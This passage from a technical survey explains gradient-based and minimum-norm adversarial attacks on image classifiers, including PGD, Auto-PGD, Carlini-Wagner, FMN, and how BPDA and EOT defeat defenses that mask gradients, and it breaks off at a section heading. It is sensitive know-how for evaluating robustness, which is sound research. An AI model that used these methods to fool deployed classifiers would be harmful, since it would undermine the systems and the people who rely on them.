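Some variants add momentum. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes one in which each step follows the sign of a weighted running total of past gradients.

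### Projecting onto the ball

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the projection clips each pixel value separately, first to [x − ε, x + ε] and then to [0, 1].

If the perturbation δ is longer than ε, the ℓ2 projection shrinks it by multiplying every entry by ε/‖δ‖₂. For example, δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) has length 0.5, so with ε = 0.25 the projection halves it to (0.15, 0, −0.2, 0).

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* points out that in the ℓ2 case, clipping to the pixel range and then shrinking to the ball always gives an allowed perturbation, but it may not be the nearest one. Suppose δ = (0.3, 0.4), the budget is 0.25, and the first pixel can rise by only 0.1. Clipping gives (0.1, 0.4), and shrinking then gives about (0.061, 0.243). The nearest allowed perturbation is about (0.1, 0.229), which raises the first pixel by the full 0.1.

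Under an ℓ1 limit, the correction to each pixel depends on all the others. The projection subtracts the same amount τ from the absolute value of every entry and sets to zero any entry whose absolute value is below τ. The remaining absolute values must add up to ε, so finding τ requires sorting the entries or searching for the right value. For δ = (0.5, 0.1, −0.4) and ε = 0.5, τ is 0.2 and the result is (0.3, 0, −0.2).

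The gradient step is awkward under an ℓ1 limit too. The steepest step changes only the pixel with the largest gradient, so an attack needs many steps to alter many pixels, and the projection may erase the smaller changes. The pixel range complicates the projection further, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) derive exact projection formulas for ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 balls combined with limits on each pixel in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*.

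### A one-pixel example

Suppose the attacker can change a single pixel by δ, between −0.5 and 0.5. Let L(δ) be the change in the loss from its value on the unmodified image, and let it equal the larger of

0.6δ − δ² and −0.5δ − 0.1.

The classifier makes an error when L exceeds 0.12. The first expression peaks at δ = 0.3, where L is only 0.09. The second rises to the left and reaches 0.15 at δ = −0.5. The ball therefore contains errors, all to the left of δ = −0.44.

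At δ = 0 the slope of the loss is 0.6, so FGSM moves right by the whole budget to δ = 0.5, which is past the peak of the loss. The table compares this result with PGD runs that use a step size of 0.1.

| Attack | Start | Points visited | Loss at those points | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | no |
| PGD | 0 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.05, 0.08, 0.09 | no |
| PGD | 0.45 | 0.35, 0.25, 0.35, … | 0.0875 at each | no |
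| PGD | −0.2 | −0.3, −0.4, −0.5 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | yes |

If PGD starts at 0, it stops at the top of the hill, where the gradient is zero. If it starts at 0.45, it jumps back and forth across the top forever. If it starts at −0.2, it climbs the other slope until it reaches −0.5, where the projection cancels every further step to the left.

The two expressions are equal at about δ = −0.084. The attack finds an error from every start to the left of this point and from none to the right. The basic iterative method always fails here because it starts at the unmodified image, where δ = 0. A uniform random start succeeds with probability about 0.42, so three independent starts find the error with probability 1 − 0.584³, or about 80%. Ten starts raise this to 99.5%.

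*On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) describes the same structure in many dimensions. It studies an idealized attack that moves continuously along the gradient of a smooth loss. Each starting point leads to a single resting point, so the starting points divide into regions, one for each resting point. When a pixel reaches its ℓ∞ limit, the attack ignores that pixel's gradient and moves along the face of the cube by changing the other pixels.

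### Is PGD the strongest first-order attack?

A first-order attack uses the gradients of the loss but not its second derivatives. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack would find significantly higher local maxima than PGD does. If they were right, a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand all first-order attacks, so they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary.

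The conjecture was surprising because the loss of a deep network has many local maxima inside the ball, and a gradient method can get stuck at any of them. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five MNIST and five CIFAR-10 images, and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. This was true of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the losses were much lower with adversarial training.

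The runs found different maxima. Their endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the perturbations were nearly perpendicular to one another. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. These results suggest that the loss has many separate peaks of similar height, so it hardly matters which one an attack reaches.

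Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment does not rule out isolated maxima with much higher losses. They argued only that first-order methods would have trouble finding them, and compared this to cryptography, which protects against attackers with limited computing power. For example, if the starting points that lead to such a maximum fill one-millionth of the ball, 100,000 random starts have only about a 10% chance of including one.

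Smooth, consistent loss curves are also poor evidence of robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks that classify images of clothing. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies had similar average loss curves and similar agreement between successive gradients. The networks differed more clearly in the number of steps before the first error.

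Mądry and colleagues' tests on MNIST show that the starting point matters for some images. The table gives the accuracy of their adversarially trained network at ε = 0.3.

| Attack | Steps | Starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

With 40 steps, using 20 starts instead of one exposed errors on another 2.8% of the test images. For those images, only some of the peaks were high enough to cause an error, as in the one-pixel example. Starts with similar losses are therefore not always interchangeable, because a small difference in loss can determine whether the classifier errs.

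Other attacks in the same tests reduced accuracy less than the strongest PGD attack. A targeted attack left accuracy at 92.7%, and PGD on the logit difference (the highest incorrect logit minus the correct one) left it at 94.0%. Transfer attacks from other networks left it above 95%. These results support the conjecture, but they come from only a few attacks, mostly with a single start.

### Later attacks on the released networks

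Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to do better. They released another MNIST network trained in the same way and kept a public list of white-box attacks on it, *mnist challenge* (2017), until May 2022. These are some of the entries:

| Attack | Date | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 starts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| First-order attack on the logit difference, with the best target class | May 2018 | 88.85% |
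| Square Attack | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| PGD with starts chosen to vary the network's outputs | February 2020 | 88.13% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

Nearly four years of work lowered the accuracy by 1.62 percentage points, or 162 of the 10,000 test images. The conjecture held up well if "significantly" allows for a difference of that size. However, PGD on cross-entropy with uniform random starts was not the strongest first-order attack, since changing the loss or the choice of starting points was enough to beat it.

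Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes the image at random and uses the classifier's scores to decide which changes to keep. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran it on the same network and found that it lowered accuracy to 88.56%, while a single run of their improved version of PGD lowered it only to 90.57%. Some errors on this network are evidently easier to find by random search than by following the gradient.

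On CIFAR-10, gradient-based attacks were more effective than Square Attack, which does not use gradients. Against the network in the *cifar10 challenge* (2017), 20-step PGD reduced accuracy to 47.04% with one start and 45.21% with ten restarts, while Square Attack alone left it at 53.10%. The best entry on the challenge's leaderboard, from August 2018, reduced accuracy to 44.71%. Croce and Hein later reached 44.04% with AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that includes Square Attack.

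### How the step size can make PGD fail

PGD with N steps of size α cannot change any pixel by more than Nα after the random start. If Nα is much smaller than the budget, the attack may end before it reaches the edge of the ball, which FGSM reaches in one step. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports this failure in classifiers of cybersecurity data. With a step size of 0.01, PGD was weaker than FGSM on both datasets tested. It became steadily stronger as the step size grew, and overtook FGSM at step sizes of 0.05 and above.

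A step that is too long makes the attack overshoot. In the one-pixel example, a step of 0.4 from δ = 0 leads to 0.4, where the slope is negative, so the next step leads back to 0. The attack then alternates between these points and never reaches the peak at 0.3. If the program returns the last point instead of the best one, it returns the unmodified image after any even number of steps.

Croce and Hein note that a fixed step size does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems. In their tests, the loss leveled off after a few steps unless the step size was extremely small, and such small steps did not give better final results. The number of steps alone is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

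### How the loss can make PGD fail

Cross-entropy can rise without causing an error, as the section on the min-max objective showed. It also has a numerical weakness. Its gradient with respect to the image is

∇L = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where p_y and z_y are the probability and logit of the correct class, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so all the terms nearly vanish. A computer may round them to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, and PGD stops moving.

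Multiplying all the logits by 100 can have this effect without changing any prediction. If the logits are (5, 3, 1) and the first class is correct, the second class has a probability of about 0.12. Multiplying by 100 gives logits of (500, 300, 100) and reduces this probability to about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit floating-point format is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero.

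Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defense with this problem. Its gradients were zero at almost every pixel, which made PGD on cross-entropy ineffective. Just dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Even their improved PGD measured a robust accuracy of 79.67% with cross-entropy on the original logits, compared with 41.16% with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits.

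That loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − best wrong logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

The numerator of the DLR loss is the margin over the strongest rival class. Dividing by another difference of logits cancels any factor common to all the logits, so (5, 3, 1) and (500, 300, 100) give the same loss, −2/4 = −200/400 = −0.5. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the answer is correct and is positive only when it is wrong. It requires at least three classes. A targeted version replaces the strongest rival with a chosen class and adjusts the denominator, and Croce and Hein usually run it once for each of nine target classes.

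The plain logit difference also avoids the exponentials that cause the rounding to zero. But it still scales with the logits, so Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could in principle hide its gradient too.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's improved attack, adjusts the step size automatically, so the user sets only the number of steps. It begins with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the entire ball, and shortens it as the search goes on. The early steps explore the ball, and the later ones increase the loss further near the best point found.

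Auto-PGD decides whether to shorten the step at fixed checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the steps, and later ones are closer together. In a run of 100 steps they fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, the attack halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

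After halving the step size, the attack returns to the point with the highest loss so far. If it halves the step size at each of the first seven checkpoints, the last few steps have size ε/64.

Auto-PGD also uses momentum. It computes an ordinary PGD step, takes 75% of it and adds 25% of the previous move, then projects the result. In the one-pixel example, Auto-PGD starts at 0 and jumps to 0.5. The slope there is negative, so the second step goes to −0.125, past the dividing point at −0.084. The third step reaches −0.5, where the classifier errs, so the long early steps made a random restart unnecessary in this example.

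Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The table gives average robust accuracy for Auto-PGD and for the fixed-step version that most often performed best. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Loss | Fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
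| Logit difference | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss strengthened the attack more than adapting the step size did. For fixed-step PGD, replacing cross-entropy with either alternative lowered average robust accuracy by more than 4 points, while adapting the step size lowered it by 1 to 2 points. The DLR loss was also more dependable than the logit difference, which was up to 21% worse on individual networks and never more than 5% better.

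With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six versions on 32 of the 43 networks. Most of the networks where it lost had masked gradients, and a constant step of 2ε worked best on them.

The attacker still has to choose the number of steps, and the usual 100 may be too few. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* ran Auto-PGD for up to 500 steps on 88 CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 steps on 85 ImageNet images. Many runs found their highest loss well after step 100, and even the longer limits were sometimes too short. Auto-PGD is designed to explore for longer when it has more steps, which explains part of the delay. But Croce and Hein also found that runs with more steps ended with higher losses.

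Auto-PGD remains in use. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), for example, describes it as part of the method for evaluating a new defense.

### Refinements published in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has addressed the computation PGD requires, its use of the gradient's sign and its rounding errors. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation by detecting cycles like the one between 0.25 and 0.35 in the one-pixel example. With a fixed step and no momentum, the next point depends only on the current one. If the attack returns to a point it has visited, it will repeat the same path, so it can stop without missing any misclassifications that more steps would find.

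Doldo and colleagues tested this on 12 adversarially robust networks with a limit of 1,000 steps per image. On one ImageNet network, total steps fell from 29.1 million to 2.7 million, and robust accuracy was 58.15% either way. The largest reduction on any network was 96%, but on two networks steps fell by less than 2% because PGD rarely entered a cycle. Successful attacks were usually short, with a median of two or three steps on every network, so almost all the computation went into images that PGD never caused the network to misclassify.

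They also report that fixed-step PGD is often stronger than Auto-PGD, but their comparison is doubtful. For one CIFAR-10 network, they give a robust accuracy of 69.35% under Auto-PGD and 62.02% under PGD. Croce and Hein had measured 61.74% on that network with Auto-PGD, using the same loss and fewer steps. The gap between the two Auto-PGD results is too large to be chance, so Doldo and colleagues probably ran Auto-PGD in a way that weakened it. Their savings do not depend on this comparison.

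The sign step discards the size of the gradient. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that this amounts to setting each pixel's step size from the current gradient alone, which can prevent convergence even on convex problems. Its attack instead scales each step by the gradients accumulated over the whole run, as the training algorithm AdaGrad does, and adds momentum. The steps shorten as the gradients accumulate, so the attack can converge to a maximum instead of overshooting it.

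Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, returned to the numerical weakness of cross-entropy. They kept cross-entropy but rescaled the logits at every step so that the gap between the two largest always equals a chosen number t. An earlier version of the method used t = 1 because it worked well in experiments. Yu and colleagues derived the value of t that minimizes the worst-case rounding error relative to the size of the gradient.

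The two-class case shows why a best value exists. While the classifier is still correct, the size of the gradient is proportional to t/(1 + eᵗ). A small t shrinks the numerator, and a large t makes the classifier so confident that the gradient vanishes. The expression peaks at 0.278, when t is about 1.28. At t = 1 it is 0.269, so the earlier choice was already close to the best for two classes. At t = 20 it is about 0.00000004. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Yu and colleagues found that the new loss produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy, the logit difference, DLR or the earlier version.

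## Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation

PGD takes a fixed budget ε and looks for the highest loss inside the ball. A minimum-norm attack requires an error and looks for the smallest perturbation that causes one:

minimize ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The size of the exact solution is the robust radius of x. The classifier is robust at x for every ε below this radius and for none above it, so there is no need to solve a separate problem for each ε. PGD must be run again for each new ε.

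An attack can overestimate the radius but never underestimate it, because any error it finds is at least as far away as the nearest one. The five images from the section on the definition have radii of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. If an attack finds every radius except the fourth, for which it returns 0.07, the robust accuracy estimated from its distances at ε = 0.06 is 40%, but the true figure is 20%. At ε = 0.03 the estimate is correct, since both 0.05 and 0.07 exceed ε.

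### The penalty method

The requirement that the classifier err is hard to optimize because the answer jumps from one class to another. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a smooth penalty. They chose a target class t and minimized

c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t),

where L is the loss for class t and the constant c sets the price of distance. If c is too high, the perturbation stays too small to reach the target class. If c is too low, it goes farther than necessary. The attack therefore repeats the minimization for different values of c and keeps the closest success.

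For each minimization they used a version of L-BFGS that respects the pixel limits. L-BFGS estimates a function's curvature from successive gradients. They noted that the method would be exact for a convex loss, but a network's loss is not convex. The method is also slow. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) measured more than 50 seconds per image on one CIFAR-10 network.

### DeepFool

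DeepFool avoids the search over c by using the exact solution for a linear classifier. If the score is s and the weights are w, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that brings the score to zero is

δ = −s · w/‖w‖₂².

For a network, DeepFool replaces w with the gradient of the score and takes this step. It then recomputes the score and gradient at the new point and repeats until the predicted class changes. This is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. The steps often end exactly on the boundary, so the attack lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to cross it. With several classes, each step moves toward the nearest estimated boundary with another class.

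On the same CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image. Its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 norm, against 2.4% for L-BFGS and 12% for FGSM. The comparison is unfair to FGSM because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave it a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

DeepFool stops at the first error it reaches, which may not be the nearest. Suppose two pixels can change, and the score is

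1 − 5δ₁ − 50δ₂².

At the original image, the score's gradient is zero along the second pixel, so DeepFool changes only the first and reaches the boundary at (0.2, 0), a distance of 0.2. The nearest boundary points are (0.05, 0.122) and (0.05, −0.122), at a distance of 0.132, so DeepFool overestimates the radius by about half. Moving along the boundary in either direction from (0.2, 0) would have brought it closer to the original image.

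### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the penalty method and changed what it penalizes. Their ℓ2 attack minimizes

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(best other logit − target logit, 0).

The constant c now multiplies the second term, so a larger c favors reaching the target class. That term falls to zero once the target logit equals the largest other logit, so moving farther does not reduce it, whereas cross-entropy keeps falling beyond the decision boundary.

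The linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5) gives the example image a score of 1, so its ℓ2 radius for that image is 0.436. The table compares the size of the best perturbation under each penalty.

| c | Logit margin | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.229, no error | 0.151, no error |
| 0.5 | 0.436, on the boundary | 0.323, no error |
| 1 | 0.436, on the boundary | 0.519, error |

With the logit margin, every c above 0.381 gives the exact radius, whereas cross-entropy gives it only at c = 0.762. In a deep network the logit margin still needs a search over c, because when c is large, distance has almost no effect on the first steps. The attack uses binary search to look for the smallest c that succeeds.

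Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties on MNIST with randomly chosen target classes, running 10,000 gradient steps for each of 20 values of c. The logit margin and cross-entropy always succeeded, with average perturbations of 3.47 and 4.35 respectively. Three penalties based on probabilities succeeded only 44% to 55% of the time. The probability of the target class barely changes near the original image, so the search needs an enormous c to leave that region. Once it does, the gradient grows so quickly that the distance term no longer matters.

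To keep pixels valid, the attack writes the new image as

x + δ = (tanh(w) + 1)/2

and searches over w. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every w gives pixel values between 0 and 1, and the attack can use optimizers with momentum, which clipping would disrupt. This choice mattered less than the penalty, since clipping after each step gave an average of 3.41.

The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest pixel change, so gradient descent on it shrinks the change to one pixel while the change to another grows, then does the reverse. The ℓ∞ version of the attack therefore replaces the norm with a penalty on every pixel change above a threshold τ, and lowers τ by 10% whenever all the changes are below it.

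When the attack could use the easiest target class, its average ℓ2 perturbation on CIFAR-10 was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. On ImageNet the figures were 0.32 and 0.91. The ℓ2 attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks.

### How it broke defensive distillation

The attack's best-known target was defensive distillation, a defense that had reportedly cut attackers' success rate from 95% to 0.5%. The defender trains a first network with its logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax. The defender then trains a second network of the same design, also at temperature T, to reproduce the first one's probabilities, and sets T to 1 when the second network classifies new images.

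The second network learns logits about T times as large to produce confident probabilities despite the division. Carlini and Wagner found that the average ℓ1 norm of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482 at T = 100. Once the division is removed, the gradient rounds to zero, as it did for PGD in the previous section, so L-BFGS and DeepFool stop at the starting image.

The logit margin bypasses the softmax, and the new attacks succeeded on every image. That alone proves little, since an attack with no limit on distance should always succeed eventually. The sizes of the perturbations are more informative. These are averages for randomly chosen target classes:

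| Network | MNIST, ℓ2 | MNIST, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.76 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.013 |
| Distilled | 2.2 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no robustness. This fits their MNIST results better than their CIFAR-10 results, where the distances rose by roughly 80%. But the CIFAR-10 distance of 0.023 is still less than six brightness steps, so the distilled network was far less robust than an attack success rate of 0.5% had suggested.

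Existing attacks needed only small changes to work against defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by T before computing the loss made L-BFGS work again. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), a short paper the same two researchers had released a month earlier, adapted a standard attack in a similar way. The adapted attack reached the chosen class on 96.4% of MNIST images by changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels.

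### Adjusting the budget during the attack

Repeating a long minimization for many values of c takes a lot of computation. The attack in Croce and Hein's *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) instead follows the decision boundary towards the point closest to the original input. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack similar to PGD that changes ε after every step.

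The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) starts at the original image and alternates between updating ε and updating δ. Until it finds a misclassified image, it sets ε to the current size of δ plus an estimate of the remaining distance to the decision boundary. This estimate is the logit margin divided by the dual norm of the margin's gradient, which is exact for a linear classifier. After that, it shrinks ε by a small fraction whenever the current image is misclassified and enlarges it by a small fraction otherwise. To update δ, it takes a gradient step that lowers the margin, projects δ onto the ball of radius ε, and clips the pixels to their valid range.

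The image therefore crosses the boundary back and forth while moving along it towards a point closer to the original image. Both the step size and the changes to ε shrink over the run, so the oscillation dies out.

FMN works for ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Its clearest gains were under ℓ1, where its median perturbation on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 3.04, compared with 3.75 and 4.79 for two boundary-following attacks. Under ℓ∞, it came within 10% of its 1,000-query result after only 14 to 22 queries on three CIFAR-10 networks. It did slightly worse than competing attacks on some robust MNIST networks, which Pintor and colleagues attribute to noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images.

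### How far attacks overshoot

On very small networks, researchers can compare the radius an attack finds with the true radius. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) narrowed down the true radius with a binary search. At each step, a program either found an error within a given distance or proved that none existed. Although their MNIST network had fewer than 100 hidden units, the program finished only 38 of 90 ℓ∞ searches on the ordinarily trained version.

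In those 38 cases, the Carlini and Wagner attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.042, while the true minimum averaged 0.038. In many cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found, because the attack had at first followed the gradient away from the nearest error. Random starting points helped little. After a small step towards the nearest error, the attack moved in the right direction, but an attacker would not know which way to step.

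Combining attacks reduces the overshoot. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) took the smallest distance found by a pool of strong attacks and compared it with the exact minimum computed by a solver. The pool's distances were too large by an average of 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. Exact solvers can't handle large networks, so the overshoot for them is unknown.

### The curve of robust accuracy

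The radii of a set of test images determine the robustness curve:

ρ(ε) = share of test images whose robust radius is greater than ε.

The curve starts at clean accuracy and never rises. The area under it equals the average robust radius, because an image with radius r adds to the height of the curve at every ε from 0 to r. For the five images at the start of this section, the area is 0.036. The curve computed from an attack's distances lies on or above the true one.

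*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert and Göpfert, 2019) proposed replacing robust accuracy at a single ε with robustness curves. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) showed that the choice of ε and norm can strongly bias a comparison between classifiers, but noted that the curves require a great deal of computation for large networks.

Curves also provide a way to grade attacks. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, first build the best curve they can by taking, for each image, the smallest distance that any attack in a pool found. Let R be clean accuracy multiplied by the ε at which this best curve reaches zero. An attack's optimality is then

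(R − area under its own curve) / (R − area under the best curve).

In the five-image example, R is 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08. The attack that returned 0.07 for the fourth image has an area of 0.040, so its optimality is 0.040/0.044, or 91%.

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each 2,000 passes through the network per image. None scored 100%. A widely used version of DeepFool scored 41% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2. Auto-PGD, which was designed for a fixed ε, was among the best attacks once the benchmark added a search for the smallest ε at which it succeeded. An attack's implementation mattered as much as its algorithm. Under ℓ1, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in another software library scored about 26% because its default of five random starts used up the 2,000 passes before it could try smaller values of ε.

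### Building an ensemble under a query budget

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) turn such a pool into a standard test. It contains seven minimum-norm methods, including FMN and a version of Auto-PGD that adjusts ε in the same way. Each can also target any of nine wrong classes, and most can start from random points. Running every variant would take too long, so they look for a combination that comes close to the pool's best curve within 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network.

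The greedy selection starts with no attacks and compares every way of giving one attack more queries, in multiples of 100 up to 1,000. It makes the change that adds the most optimality per extra query, averaged over 17 training defenses, and repeats until no queries are left. For ℓ∞ and 4,000 queries, this gives FMN 800 queries and divides the rest among runs of the modified Auto-PGD with two losses.

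They then compared the ensembles with AutoAttack on 13 defenses that were not used in the selection. AutoAttack tests only one ε at a time, so they ran it at ten values of ε and joined the results with straight lines. The table shows the number of defenses on which the 12,000-query ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack.

| Norm | Whole curve | Standard ε only | Average robust accuracy at standard ε, relative to AutoAttack |
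|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The results are most convincing under ℓ2, where even the 4,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard ε on all 13 defenses. On one ImageNet network, robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the largest ensemble.

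The whole-curve comparison favors the ensembles because the greedy selection maximizes the same score that the comparison uses. The straight lines between AutoAttack's ten budgets can also make it look weaker there. Under ℓ∞ at the standard ε, the most common test, AutoAttack remains slightly stronger. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool relies entirely on gradients, so it can't fairly test a defense that masks them, whereas AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack.

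### Rankings at a single budget

The robustness curves of two networks can cross, so that which network ranks higher depends on ε. Scionis and colleagues found such a pair on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2. At the standard ε of 0.5, a network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations had 70.3% robust accuracy, and one trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations had 58.9%. The order reverses at larger values of ε, and the second network has a slightly larger area under its curve.

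They also used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 defenses at each of ten perturbation budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 changed rank by at least five places across those budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, all ten defenses changed rank by at least two places.

Some of this reordering is expected. At a tiny ε the ranking nearly matches the one by clean accuracy, and at a very large ε nearly every network's accuracy is close to zero, so small differences can reorder many of them. Under ℓ∞, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair that changed order beyond the standard budget. A leaderboard at 8/255 is therefore good evidence of which network is better at that budget, but weaker evidence of which is more robust in general, especially under another norm. The CIFAR-10 network with the best ℓ∞ curve came 16th of 20 under ℓ2.

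One way to rank defenses without choosing an ε is to divide the area under each network's curve by the area under an ideal curve. The ideal curve uses, for each image, the largest distance that any network in the comparison achieved. This method still involves a choice, because area gives equal weight to every budget. A network can therefore raise its score by resisting large perturbations that matter little in a particular application.

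Testing at a fixed ε works well when the threat model is already stated. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255, robustness at 16/255 is irrelevant, and two networks trained for 8/255 are best compared at 8/255. Testing at a fixed ε also takes less computation, because the attack can stop working on an image once it finds a misclassified point inside the ball, instead of looking for a closer one. On a network with no ℓ∞ robustness at the standard ε, AutoAttack needed only 192 queries per image.

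## What a failed attack shows about robustness

A failed attack does not prove that a classifier is robust at an image, because a single error anywhere inside the norm ball disproves robustness and the attack may have missed one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method can.

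Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and it can be far too high. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on unmodified images, and an attack reduces its accuracy to 50%. If the attack finds an error in 95% of the balls that contain one, the true robust accuracy is about 47%. If it finds an error in only half of those balls, every ball contains an error and the true robust accuracy is 0%. For large networks, nobody knows this success rate. A high measured accuracy may come from a strong defense or a weak attack, and Scionis and colleagues note that AutoAttack, the standard test, cannot distinguish the two.

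Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy. If proofs show that a classifier is correct throughout the epsilon-ball for 40% of the test images, its robust accuracy on that test set is at least 40%, whatever attacks anyone invents later.

### How a defense hides its gradients

Gradient masking often makes a classifier seem more robust than it is. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, multiplying the logits of an ordinary film-review classifier by a large constant raised its accuracy under a word-substitution attack from 18% to 54%, even though this scaling changes none of the classifier's predictions.

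Training can accidentally cause masking, as it did in the Inception network trained on one-step examples. Athalye and colleagues studied defenses whose design makes masking unavoidable, and called the effect obfuscated gradients. This effect takes three forms, each with its own countermeasure.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defense includes a step with no useful slope. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 0.5). A rounded value stays constant until it jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD does not move. An attacker can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which uses the real defense to compute the loss but replaces the step that has no useful slope with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

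Rounding barely changes an image, so the stand-in can return its input. At the image (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), this gives the gradient of the undefended classifier, and a signed step of 0.3 leads to (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), as it did for FGSM. Rounding leaves the new image unchanged, and its score is −0.05, so the attack succeeds. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack became far weaker or useless when they also used the stand-in to compute the loss.

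Stochastic gradients occur when a defense changes the image or the network at random each time it runs. A gradient computed from one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Suppose each draw gives a pixel's gradient as +1 with probability 60% and −1 otherwise. One draw gives the right sign 60% of the time, the average of 25 draws about 85%, and the average of 101 draws about 98%.

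Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defense runs a long loop before classifying, such as a search for a similar but cleaner image. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes from every pass, so a slope of 0.5 in each of 100 passes gives a product of about 10⁻³⁰. The attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. To do this, the attacker writes the image as h(z), where h is a differentiable function that produces only such images, and adjusts z instead of the pixels.

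### Nine defenses from one conference

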